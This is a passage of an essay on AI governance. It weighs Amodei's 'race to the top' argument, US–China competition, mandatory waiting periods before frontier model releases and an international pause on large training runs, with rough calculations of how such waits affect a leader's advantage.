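Amodei replies that voluntary steps create a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Anthropic also has to stay near the front to have the most influence, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead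 speeds up the field. Recruitment may spread practices that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of its lead, so a long wait would probably need a law.

Competition with China is the most common argument against such a law. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

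Waiting periods would use up that lead more slowly than their length suggests. In the example above, a 90-day wait for each of three frontier models a year would set the leader back about two months annually, so a six-month lead over a competitor that never waited would last almost three years. It might last longer, because a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. But if each new model speeds up research by much more than 1.3-fold, every wait sets the leader back further and the lead runs out sooner.

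The AI Futures Project argues instead for a pause and an international agreement. If, as it forecasts, AI that can outperform the best human researchers is likely to arrive in 2027, there may be time for only a few waits of 60 to 90 days before then, which helps explain its position. A pause on large training runs would also be easier to define than a limit on the rate of progress, because inspectors could look for large clusters of chips and their electricity use without agreeing on how to measure capability.

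If the computing power of chips sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year during a pause and algorithms improved threefold a year, a developer that resumed after one year could increase its effective compute about 7.5-fold at once. To prevent this, a pause agreement would also have to cover algorithm research and chip production, or limit how fast developers could scale up afterwards.
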